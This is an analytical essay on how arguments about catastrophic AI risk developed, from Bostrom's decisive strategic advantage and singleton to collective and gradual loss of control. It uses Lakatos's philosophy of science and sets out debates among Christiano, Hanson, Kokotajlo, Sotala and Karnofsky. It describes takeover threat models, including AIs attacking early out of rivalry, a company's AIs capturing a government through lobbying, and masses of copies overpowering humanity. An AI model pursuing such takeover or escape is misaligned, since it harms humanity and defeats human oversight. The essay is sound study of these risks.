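# How AI risk arguments moved from a single dominant AI to collective and gradual loss of human control

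## What are a singleton, a decisive strategic advantage and a hard core?

People who argue that artificial intelligence (AI) poses a catastrophic risk describe how AI systems could kill most people or take away humanity's power over its own future. The best-known argument, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is that a single AI system might gain enough of an advantage over everyone else to dominate the world, and might then pursue aims that leave no room for people. Many later writers expect an equally bad outcome without a single dominant system. Some think many AI systems could end human control together, and others think people will hand it over gradually.

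All these arguments contain a *capability premise*, a claim about how much AI systems will be able to do relative to humans or to each other. The arguments differ most in this premise. This section defines terms for comparing them, some from Bostrom and others from the philosophy of science.

### Basic terms

A *superintelligence* is a system that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. An *existential catastrophe* is an event that wipes out humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. The term also covers cases where humanity survives but can never recover. A *misaligned AI* is one whose aims differ from what its developers or users want.

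*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or more. A *discontinuity* is a sudden jump in capability well above the previous trend.

### Having the advantage and using it

The term *decisive strategic advantage* comes from Bostrom's 2014 book. An agent, such as an AI system, a company or a state, has one when its lead over everybody else in technology or other sources of power is large enough for it to take control of the entire world. No fixed level of capability is enough, because the advantage depends on what others have. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient for world domination in the year 1000 might be insufficient today. An AI system could therefore lose such an advantage just because others caught up.

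*Singleton* is an older and much broader term. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, borrowed it from set theory, where it means a set with one member. He used it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. Its domain must include everyone close enough to interfere with it, so a world government on Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within that range.

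Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nobody could thwart its plans, so the agency need not be an AI or a tyrant. A moral code could also produce one. Suppose that the code requires its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents live by it and can check on one another, outsiders have a selfish reason to join, and the code may spread to everybody. If it also prescribes enough to coordinate behaviour across world society, the result is a singleton, although no one is in charge in the ordinary sense. Many independent agents within a singleton may pursue conflicting goals, as citizens of a liberal democracy do. All these singletons could solve global coordination problems, for instance by stopping an arms race.

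A singleton could be good or bad. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one, and he saw reasons to want a good one. The worry is that a bad singleton would have no rivals and its people would have nowhere else to go. When a single state ruins its economy, by contrast, its rivals may overtake it and its people may leave.

A decisive strategic advantage is a position relative to others, while a singleton is a way of organising the world. The first can lead to the second, since an agency far enough ahead in AI could use its lead to stop everyone else from catching up. But *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a post in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, treats as a separate question whether a project that gains the advantage will use it to form a singleton.

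One reader of the post suggested that the United States may have had a decisive strategic advantage just after the Second World War and not used it. For a few years it alone had atomic bombs, and it did not try to conquer the world with them. Other readers doubted that the advantage was decisive. One wrote that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities might only have prompted it to overrun the rest of Europe. Another added that a country facing even odds of hegemony and destruction would probably hold back, whereas an AI system with no aversion to risk might take the gamble. The historical case is doubtful, but the distinction does not depend on it, because an agent may be able to dominate the world and choose not to.

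A singleton can also come about without any agent ever having a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom suggested that states might agree to one if the harm from failing to coordinate became clear enough, perhaps after a war with weapons of mass destruction. A *multipolar scenario* is a future in which no single agent takes over the world. It could still end in a singleton in the broad sense if its many agents settled on norms that they all enforced, so rejecting the idea that one AI will conquer the world does not rule out a singleton.

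### Three comparisons of power

The claim that AI will be "more powerful than us" can be based on any of three comparisons: the leading AI system against its nearest rival, one AI system against all of humanity, or all AI systems together against all of humanity. A crude model helps distinguish them. Let *h* be the power of humanity, including the tools it still controls. Let *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and so on be the power of each AI system that acts as a separate unit, from strongest to weakest.

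| Comparison | Condition |
|---|---|
| Leading AI against its nearest rival | *a*₁ > *a*₂ |
| One AI against all of humanity | *a*₁ > *h* |
| All AIs together against all of humanity | *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + … > *h* |
| Decisive strategic advantage | *a*₁ > *h* + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + … |

An AI has a decisive strategic advantage only if the second comparison comes out in its favour even when every rival AI is counted on humanity's side. Such an AI must also have a large lead over its nearest rival, but a large lead does not guarantee a decisive strategic advantage. If humanity has a power of 10 and two AI systems have 12 and 11, each system outmatches humanity on its own, and together they have more than twice its power. Yet neither has a decisive strategic advantage, because even the leader's 12 would face a combined 21. Similarly, a thousand AI systems with a power of 0.1 each would be far weaker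 than humanity individually, but together they would have a power of 100.

The second case resembles one that KatjaGrace described. All the running copies of an AI program might together far surpass the rest of humanity, for example in the economic value of their work, without the program having a decisive strategic advantage. The copies may not form one strategic unit, since different parties across society may control them. KatjaGrace took this to be the usual outcome for a new technology. A company might sell versions of its AI to many organisations, each adapted to the buyer's goals. The AI would then be everywhere, but the resulting agents would act on behalf of much of society.

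A thousand copies that plan and act jointly therefore count in the model as a single large *a*₁, while a thousand copies that serve rival firms count as a thousand small terms. The total is the same in both cases, but it could amount to a decisive strategic advantage only in the first.

The model is also crude because the power of separate actors does not simply add up. Readers of KatjaGrace's post discussed Cortés and Pizarro, who each set out with a few hundred men and brought down an empire of millions. Some disputed that this showed a decisive advantage, because disease had helped the Spaniards and many local rebels had joined them. Another reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, answered that an AI system could also find human allies, and might win a war fought mainly between human factions. An agent that can divide its opponents needs less power than the inequality requires, because it only has to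 defeat the opposition that actually forms.

### Lakatos on how theories change

To decide whether the writers who gave up the single dominant AI revised Bostrom's argument or replaced it, we need an account of what makes a changed theory still the same theory. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, gave one in a 1970 essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. He wanted to understand why good scientists so often keep a theory after its predictions have failed, and when they are right to do so. On a simple reading of Karl Popper, the philosopher whose work Lakatos was trying to improve, they should drop the theory as soon as observation refutes it.

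Part of the trouble with that advice is logical. Newton's laws by themselves do not imply where a planet will be tonight. An astronomer has to add assumptions about the number, masses and positions of celestial bodies. If the planet turns up somewhere other than predicted, at least one of the laws or assumptions is false, but we cannot tell which by logic alone.

Lakatos held that scientists settle it by a standing decision. They work within a *research programme*, a series of theories that share a *hard core* of claims that adherents do not give up when predictions fail. In the Newtonian programme, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Around the core is a *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions, which adherents adjust or replace when a prediction fails. A core is harder to identify than the metaphor suggests because, as Lakatos conceded in a footnote, it develops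 slowly through trial and error. Adherents may also abandon it if the programme stops leading to new facts.

A programme's adherents follow a *positive heuristic*, its guidance on which problems to work on and how to change the protective belt. Newton, for example, began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed, point-like sun. His third law ruled that model out, so in the next one both bodies moved round their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, next treated the bodies as balls instead of points, then made the balls spin, and then had the planets pull on one another. He made hardly any of these changes in response to an awkward observation. He knew that the early models were false and roughly what had to come next, which Lakatos considered the clearest evidence that a positive heuristic exists.

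A change to the belt is theoretically *progressive* if the new theory predicts some novel fact, one that was improbable or even impossible given earlier knowledge. It is empirically progressive if observation bears out some of these predictions. Lakatos called a series of changes progressive if it is both, and *degenerating* otherwise. Each change should add predictions, but they need to succeed only now and then.

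Two anomalies in the solar system show the difference. Uranus strayed from its calculated path. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws, changed the assumption about how many planets there are, and calculated where an unseen one would have to be. Astronomers used his calculation to find Neptune in 1846, a success that Sheehan and Misch report as the zenith of Newtonian mechanics. The second anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, whose nearest point to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newtonian theory could explain. Le Verrier tried the same remedy and proposed a planet, or a ring of debris, inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer claimed to have seen a disk crossing the Sun. Science News' *Trust in gravity isn't always the best astronomy policy* recounts that Le Verrier named the planet Vulcan and calculated when and where it should be visible.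 Nobody confirmed that it existed. Einstein explained the shift in 1915 with general relativity, a different theory of gravity.

Le Verrier changed the same part of the protective belt twice, for the same kind of reason. One change was progressive and the other a failure only because of what astronomers found afterwards. Mercury's orbit did not yet refute Newton in the 1850s because, as Lakatos observed, it was for decades one unsolved difficulty among many, and became a refutation only when a rival programme explained it better. A rival replaces a degenerating programme when it explains that programme's past successes and then predicts more. Even that verdict is provisional, because a degenerating programme can recover, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) stresses.

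People who dislike a revision often call it "ad hoc". Lakatos separated three complaints that this phrase can express:

- A revision is ad hoc in the first sense if it predicts nothing new. An astronomer who put Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds down to some unknown influence, and left it there, would be guilty of this.
- In the second sense, the revision does predict something new, but none of the new predictions succeeds. Vulcan belongs here.
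- The third sense covers revisions that escape both complaints and are still patchwork. They may even have predicted something correctly, but they do not follow from the programme's positive heuristic, so they form a string of disconnected repairs. Lakatos's example was the formula for radiation that Max Planck gave in 1900.

The third complaint is the subtlest, since a theory can be doing well by its predictions and still be open to it.

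Lakatos also applied this kind of criticism outside the natural sciences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he seems to have thought of degenerating programmes in philosophy before he thought of them in science. He was criticising the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had tried to build a logic of confirmation, which was never meant to predict observations. Lakatos charged that Carnap had set out to show how evidence supports scientific theories and had ended up with technical problems about drawing coloured balls from an urn. On this view, a programme of argument degenerates when its adherents solve only problems less interesting than the one they began with, or problems they created themselves. This broader use of the idea is helpful for assessing arguments about AI catastrophe, which combine forecasts that events can confirm with reasoning that events cannot test directly.

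In Bostrom's 2014 argument, one AI system gains a decisive strategic advantage. This claim could belong to the argument's hard core or to its belt of auxiliary assumptions. If it belonged to the hard core, the writers who gave it up have started a different research programme, even if they kept much of the old language. If it was an auxiliary assumption, they revised the same programme, as Le Verrier did when he proposed an unseen planet and kept Newton's laws. The next question would be whether their revision was more like his prediction of Neptune, which astronomers found, or of Vulcan, which does not exist.

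## How did Bostrom argue that one AI could take over the world?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that one AI would dominate the world, based on claims about how quickly AI would improve, how far apart the leading projects would be, and what an AI would do with a large lead. Early critics mostly disputed the first two claims. But the case for danger never depended on that argument alone, because in drafts from 2001 Bostrom had already described a route to disaster without a dominant AI.

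### From a fast takeoff to a decisive lead

The argument starts with the speed of takeoff. In the book's fourth chapter, Bostrom wrote the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. The system begins to supply most of it at a point Bostrom called the *crossover*, after which each improvement adds to the effort available for the next. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Growth is faster still if recalcitrance falls, but slows if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. Bostrom grouped the possible durations of this growth into minutes to days, months to years, and decades to centuries,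 and he thought the longest was the least likely.

Bostrom's argument also depends on how far the leading project is ahead of the next one. In earlier technology races, he found gaps of a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and the first American satellite followed Sputnik by about four months. Gaps like these hardly matter in a takeoff that lasts decades, because the follower passes through the same stages only a little later. But if the takeoff lasts a week, the leader may finish before the follower has started.

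In between, both projects may be taking off at once. Bostrom argued that the leader could still end up far ahead if progress accelerates. If the follower is three months behind on the same curve, the leader is 1.2 times as capable when capability doubles every year, 8 times when it doubles every month, and about 8,000 times when it doubles every week. A lag *L* and a doubling time *T* give a capability ratio of 2^(*L*/*T*). Acceleration shortens *T*, so the same three-month lag produces a growing gap in capability.

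This calculation assumes that the follower cannot copy the leader. Bostrom recognised that ideas might spread and that regulators or governments might take away a winner's gains. He still thought that a rival who watched the leader closely could need months to switch to the leader's approach. Larks, a reader in KatjaGrace's group, doubted this because a government able to see the leader's code could presumably run it. Another reader, DanielFilan, replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach would lose, and that the code might suit only the leader's computers.

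The size of the project also matters, because a small one is easier to hide. Bostrom thought that the last breakthrough might come from a small team or even one individual, if the design depended on a few basic principles and most earlier work was public. He wrote that AI research requires only a personal computer, but developers now train the leading systems in large data centres that a government can find and seize. He expected states to nationalise promising projects once they took the prospect seriously, though they might not notice in time. He also distinguished the people who build a system from those who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but they answered to the US military and, through it, to an elected government. A project that gains a decisive strategic advantage may therefore hand it to a state.

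Bostrom also argued that an AI's advantage in intelligence would translate into power. He reasoned that humans dominate the Earth because they have a slightly larger set of mental faculties than other animals, which lets them accumulate knowledge and technology over generations. An entity much more intelligent than people could do this far faster and plan better.

Katja Grace observed that people who reject the idea of one project dictating the future often do so because they don't believe the early steps of the argument, in which a project goes from less capable than the world to more capable in under a month. If that could happen, much of the rest would be easier to accept.

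### Why an AI would be likelier than people to use its lead

Bostrom, too, discussed the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted until 1949, as a possible case of a country having a decisive advantage and not using it. The United States could have threatened a first strike against any country that started a nuclear programme, as Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated. It could also have traded its monopoly for a stronger international government, and in 1946 it proposed a version of this, the Baruch plan. A United Nations agency would have controlled nuclear technology, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies.

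Bostrom then asked whether the things that hold human groups back would also hold back an AI. For people, extra resources are usually worth less the more they already have. Few would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state will not normally risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of ten times as much. But an AI might value resources in proportion to their amount, in which case it would be indifferent to both bets and would accept either at slightly better odds. People may also refuse to do certain things whatever the payoff, or stop once they have enough. And they know that revolutions often fail to produce what their leaders promised, whereas a superintelligence might foresee the outcome more clearly.

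Conspirators also have to worry about one another. Suppose sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power from the rest. Thirty-five of the sixty could then push out the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could push out the other fifteen. Any of the original hundred may therefore have good reason to defend the existing rules. An AI that is a single unified agent does not have this problem. Finally, conquering the world by nuclear war would have brought almost unthinkable losses. Conquest would be more tempting for a state that could harmlessly disarm all others at the press of a button, or could persuade their populations to disarm voluntarily.

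Some of these considerations are stronger than others. The point about cost applies to any agent with a big enough technological lead, including a human government. The point about risk shows only that an AI could lack human caution, and its developers might train some into it. The point about conspirators fails if the AI's copies serve different parties, because they might then distrust each other much as the sixty conspirators would.

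The argument so far leads to a single AI in control of the world, which would be a catastrophe only if its aims were bad for people. Long before the book, Bostrom (2002) imagined such a case in *Existential Risks*. People ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The mistake was to give the system a subgoal as if it were the final goal.

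### A 10,000-fold gain, then and now

In a guest note for Katja Grace's reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed how large a lead a small group would need. He pointed out that new technologies typically spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. A small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is big enough to make up for its size. It also has a reason to sell the technology, which is more useful when more people can use it. Anyone who expects AI to give a small group a decisive strategic advantage therefore has to explain what makes AI unusual.

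Bostrom argued mainly that AI could abruptly increase productivity. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold increase to outcompete the rest of the world. He considered an increase that large conceivable but unlikely.

World output in 2014 was about $80 trillion, 80,000 times the team's budget. A 10,000-fold gain would give the team the equivalent of $10 trillion, an eighth of world output, which Christiano acknowledged in the comments was only a modest fraction. He added that a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. This is consistent with the figures, since the team would have the equivalent of $1 trillion and governments spent roughly $1.8 trillion on their militaries that year.

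The 2026 calculations use a world output of roughly $120 trillion. The table's budgets for a leading AI company are round assumptions, not reported accounts. The last column keeps Christiano's implicit standard of an eighth of world output.

| Year and annual budget | Gain needed to equal world output | Gain needed to reach an eighth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, $1 billion | 80,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
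| 2026, $20 billion | 6,000-fold | 750-fold |
| 2026, $50 billion | 2,400-fold | 300-fold |
| 2026, $100 billion | 1,200-fold | 150-fold |

With a budget of $50 billion, the required gain is 300-fold, about 33 times smaller than in 2014. Larger budgets have closed much of the gap that Christiano thought only a technical jump could close. But a 300-fold gain still takes more than eight doublings. To complete them before a rival three months behind had begun, a company would have to double its productivity about every eleven days.

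The gain also has to be relative to everybody else. If rival companies' systems improve at the same time, the rest of the world's output rises and the gain needed is larger. A company with a $50 billion budget also spends much of it on chips, electricity and buildings from suppliers who would be among its opponents if it tried to take over the world.

A reader called diegocaleiro objected that Christiano had set the bar too high, because a project does not need to outproduce the world if it can defeat the world's main armies or steal wealth faster than others create it. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, which also takes a lot of equipment and personnel. He thought others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to rob the world and get away with it. He accepted that an AI might do well in a conflict with a completely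 unprepared world, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared when human-level AI looked plausible.

Christiano saw a more realistic path in which the value of different resources changes abruptly. If AI research suddenly became most of what matters, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. This 9,000-fold change is about as large as the productivity gain he doubted, but it requires only that the company's existing resources become more valuable relative to others. He thought this was fairly unlikely too, especially if people saw it coming. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, but disagreed about whether such changes would happen.

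### Hanson's objection that innovations spread

Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked for nine years as an AI researcher, had a more basic doubt about the jump. In his view, intelligence is an ability to do many different mental tasks, which requires a large number of good parts, so improving a system's intelligence takes many separate innovations. Other teams are looking for the same innovations, and a team that finds one usually sells access to it. Teams outside the leading project can therefore also use better software to write better software. A project that kept its discoveries to itself would stop others from building on them, but it would also give up revenue it needs to grow.

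Hanson, who doubted the scenario, restated it in his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. In this scenario, one small team's AI becomes better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined, even though others have AIs too and are trying to innovate and protect themselves. The AI then gathers resources until it can take over.

Hanson's evidence came from the history of innovation. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that most innovation comes from many small advances and occasional bigger ones, and that academic progress, measured by citations to papers, is not "lumpy" in any field. As an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another. He also thought human-level AI was at least a century away, but his objection to a single winner does not depend on that date, because AI could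 arrive sooner and still arrive in many places at once.

In the reading group, SilentCal suggested in reply that a mind that improves its own design is an entirely new field of investment, so the record of older fields may be a poor guide. Modern economic growth, which looks steady to people living with it, would look explosive to people from a premodern economy. This is a fair point about how fast the world as a whole could grow, but it does not explain why one project should get most of that growth.

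KatjaGrace observed, in Hanson's favour, that until the crossover most of a system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving similarly fast. She gave the example of writing. A lone inventor would probably have been wrong to keep it secret in the hope of seizing power, even though it could reasonably have seemed a good way to speed up self-improvement.

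### Kokotajlo's reply and his correction

Hanson's and Christiano's objections seem strongest if takeoff is slow. In August 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who studies how AI might develop, argued that even a slow takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). He later gave an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. By "soft takeoff" he means something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

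He started from the claim that, since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead has plausibly been enough to dominate the world. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Leads of that length are reasonably common in technology today. So if an AI project began a soft takeoff with such a lead and kept it for a few years, it could gain a decisive strategic advantage without any sudden jump.

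Kokotajlo argued that nobody dominated the world during the Industrial Revolution because spies and emigrants had decades to carry off ideas from an entire economy. An AI company would only have to keep its own secrets for a few years. Being known as the leader would also attract talent and investment, and a large company could lobby for regulations that kept competitors out.

He later decided that one step was badly wrong because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leading project has 300 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals discover 100 ideas a year, they are three years behind. If they start to discover 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas keep them behind for only about 0.3 years, or less than four months. Because this is only ten times the old pace, the 0.3-year lead corresponds to a three-year lead in the Industrial Revolution, not a 30-year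 one.

Kokotajlo compared the projects to two cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one enters the ramp three seconds before the other and they accelerate identically, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. This corresponds to every project hoarding all its ideas, and it matches Bostrom's picture of a fixed lag that covers more and more ground. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, most of its acceleration comes from something like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, and the gap in time shrinks a lot.

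Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong and that the corrected version supported nearly the opposite conclusion. The more widely progress is distributed, the harder it is for one project to gain a decisive strategic advantage. One commenter suggested that secrets might become easier to keep, because research could speed up much more than leaks and spying do. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leading project but was unsure whether it would help enough.

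Even with this correction, one project could still become dominant if a large share of progress is private. Kokotajlo thought that a corporation would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano accepted that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a smaller entity such as a company could. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones, and that a company taken over by its own AI systems might gain control of a government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it.

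This debate shows that Bostrom's argument depends on more than a fast-improving AI. The leading project must also make much of its progress by itself and keep the results private, or the takeoff must end before the results can spread. Hanson and Christiano did not show that these conditions are impossible, but they did show that AI could be very capable without either being met.

### Disaster by competition, in 2002 and 2004

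These objections don't apply to another of Bostrom's arguments, which doesn't require any project to pull ahead. His 2002 paper sorted existential risks into four groups. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, and "crunches" stop humanity from ever reaching a more advanced ("posthuman") stage. "Shrieks" are advanced futures that realise only a narrow part of what would be desirable. "Whimpers" are advanced civilisations that gradually and irrevocably lose the things we value.

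Bostrom tried to list the bangs in order of probability, and he put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. He also included a flawed superintelligence among the shrieks, where it takes over and pursues its faulty goals. One of his whimpers was that evolution could erode human potential or even core values. This might take a long time, but he called it a weighty concern for long-term strategy because choices made soon could make it impossible to avoid.

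An appendix explains that evolution could be much faster among machine intelligences and *uploads*, which are human minds copied from brains into computers, than among biological humans, because they can reproduce almost instantly and modify themselves. Those that spend everything on growth will tend to outcompete those that spend resources on things they enjoy. The activities that survive may be ones that we would not value, and the survivors may not be conscious.

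Bostrom used the term "hobbyists" for those who spend some of their resources on unproductive activities. If someone can enforce property rights nearly perfectly, including over cosmic distances, the hobbyists might lose only in relative terms, keeping what they have while their share of all resources falls towards zero. Otherwise, they might lose what they have and die out.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, developed the argument through two scenarios. In the first, uploads increasingly outsource their mental work to specialised modules. An upload that can rent a better arithmetic module doesn't need to do arithmetic itself, and eventually it may rent the module that makes its decisions. Uploads that keep their minds whole are less efficient and lose to those that don't. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody whose welfare matters.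 In the second scenario, the workers remain conscious, but competition leaves them nothing but repetitive toil.

Both scenarios rely on the premise that average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. Incomes have risen for two centuries because humans reproduce slowly and many people want fewer children than they could support. Uploads, however, could double their numbers in days. Even a civilisation expanding through space at the speed of light would gain resources at a rate proportional only to the square of time, which exponential population growth would eventually exceed. Without limits on reproduction, average income would fall towards subsistence.

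Bostrom considered two ways to stop competition from eliminating the capacities we value. The first was to prevent ruthless competitors from arising, which he thought hopeless because some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure for an advantage. The second was to change the conditions of competition, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep those capacities. But a country that did this alone would fall behind countries that did not. The policy would work only without outside competitors, so it required a singleton.

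Bostrom thus presented the singleton in this paper as a remedy, although he warned that an oppressive one could be permanent. He argued that we have no good reason to trust evolution to avoid the bad scenarios, but he did not claim that they would happen.

This argument rests on a different premise about capability from the takeover argument. It assumes that minds of some kind can copy themselves quickly and that those with less of what we value are more productive. No AI has to be stronger than humanity or than its nearest rival, so none of Hanson's and Christiano's objections about a single project undermine it. The argument does require that competition continues for long enough and that nobody restrains it.

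### The many-AI chapter in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom returned to competition in chapter 11 of the 2014 book, which is about multipolar scenarios. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 17*, another post from the reading group, such scenarios might arise naturally, or because people deliberately create several powerful AIs for safety. Their outcomes are harder to predict in one respect, because one has to know how the agents will interact as well as each agent's goals.

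In the chapter, Bostrom first considered a world with cheap machine substitutes for human workers, little regulation and secure property rights. Wages would fall to about the price of the substitutes, perhaps below what a person needs to live. Bostrom compared workers to horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more useful for a long time, but cars and tractors later replaced the horses. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. Owners of capital would receive practically all income and could become very rich. People without capital would depend on charity or redistribution. If new minds could draw on a common pool of resources, their numbers would probably grow until the pool ran short.

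The economist Tyler Cowen expected machines to remain complements to human work. People who worked well with them would become wealthy and employ others as personal servants. The post replies that complementarity may have dominated so far, but that once a machine can do everything a person can, it is hard to see how the person could earn more than the machine costs to run. This argument depends on machines being able to replace people at every task, but not on any machine seeking power.

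*Superintelligence* gives much less space to scenarios with many agents than to a single dominant AI. *Superintelligence 17* cautions that this emphasis probably did not reflect a wider consensus about which was more likely or more important. Hanson in particular thought outcomes with many agents were more likely.

### Does the order of dates fit a retreat?

Bostrom was circulating a draft of his evolution paper by May 2001, thirteen years before *Superintelligence* and Christiano's note, so he cannot have devised it to rescue the later argument. He also held both views at once, since the 2002 paper includes both a flawed superintelligence and the slow erosion of values. These dates rule out the simplest version of the claim that people worried about AI began with one system seizing the world, then fell back on slower disasters that are harder to refute once critics had made the takeover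 look implausible.

The dates are also compatible with a change of emphasis under pressure. Later writers may have given more attention to many-agent scenarios, which were not a new idea, because a takeover by a single AI had come to look unlikely. To find out, we would have to look at when particular writers changed their minds and what reasons they gave.

Bostrom's early papers contain only part of the later arguments. They describe consciousness and worthwhile activity disappearing, possibly over a very long time, and the victims include uploads who enjoy leisure. Anyone who expects living people to lose control of their governments and economies to AI systems has to explain why this would happen so much sooner, and why they would not stop it.

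## Could many AI systems overpower humanity if none dominates the others?

Bostrom's dominant AI had to be stronger than humanity and all rival AIs combined. Some later writers dropped this requirement but still described AI systems that turn against people. In their scenarios, the systems either cause a catastrophe without ruling the world or carry out a *collective takeover*, in which many AI systems together end human control although none dominates the others. The systems might plan this together or fail in the same way at the same time. Writers who describe such scenarios can assume less about what any one AI can do, but they usually have to assume more about how AI systems behave towards one another.

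### A catastrophe without domination

Kaj Sotala, writing for the Foundational Research Institute, thought a decisive strategic advantage was too strong a condition for catastrophe. An AI might attack and destroy human civilisation but also destroy itself. That would be a catastrophe, even though the AI never dominated the world and so never had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

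In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) therefore introduced the concept of a *major strategic advantage*. An AI has one if its technology and other strengths are great enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He defined a catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill at least 10 million people.

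Sotala also wanted an argument that depended on fewer assumptions. In the usual story, a research group builds an AI, which becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics had complained that this story depends on many specific details, and Sotala agreed. He preferred to list several routes to disaster, any one of which would be enough. For example, an AI would not have to be superintelligent if it had a few *crucial capabilities*, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation. How much skill it would need depends on the world's defences. An AI that can design pathogens could threaten a country with no vaccine industry, but might do little harm to one that can produce a vaccine in weeks.

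Sotala also argued that rivalry could make AI systems attack early. An AI with no competitors can wait until it is almost sure to win. But suppose an AI with rivals has a 5% chance of success now and would have a 60% chance next year, and that there is only a 1-in-20 chance that no rival will have taken over by then. Waiting gives it a 3% chance, so it does better to attack now. In Sotala's "wars of the desperate AIs" scenario, many misaligned and not very capable systems reason like this, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Other systems might only be trying to reach a position where they can act more freely and resist stronger AIs, rather than to take over.

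Each desperate AI attacks because it fears the others, so they don't have to cooperate. But they must care little about the consequences of failure, since most of the attacks will fail and people will presumably shut down the systems responsible.

The lower threshold makes the capability premise easier to satisfy, but it also weakens the conclusion. Ten million deaths is about one person in 800. The Covid-19 pandemic killed more, and humans remained in charge afterwards. Sotala connected the smaller disaster to the larger one through *global turbulence*, in which events challenge existing institutions and make long-term planning and coordination harder. Another out-of-control AI project might then fail even more catastrophically. This is plausible, but it adds a step to the argument, and an early disaster might instead frighten governments into stopping the next project.

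Some of Sotala's other scenarios end in a more lasting loss of control. In "the gradual takeover", companies, governments and individuals hand over functions to AI systems because it is profitable, until the systems make all the decisions. His *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) had already described a gradual shift of power, but still as a way for AIs to gain a decisive advantage over humans.

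### Hundreds of millions of copies

In the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems no more capable than people could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, because there could be so many of them.

His estimate depends on the difference between two costs. A developer needs a huge amount of computation to train an AI system, but much less to run a copy of it. Karnofsky took figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that the first system able to do roughly any intellectual work that a person can do from a computer would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run:

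10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer.

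The estimated number of copies is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power to run, there would be 30 million copies, and if it needed a tenth as much, there would be 3 billion. The number running at once also depends on how long the training took. Computers that completed it in three months would still be available afterward and could run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

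Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a newer figure in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He expected that by about 2027, the computers used to train a very powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Three million such copies would do as much mental work as 30 million to 300 million people, except when they had to wait for something in the physical world. Karnofsky's number is therefore not obviously too high, although he assumed more copies, each working at human speed.

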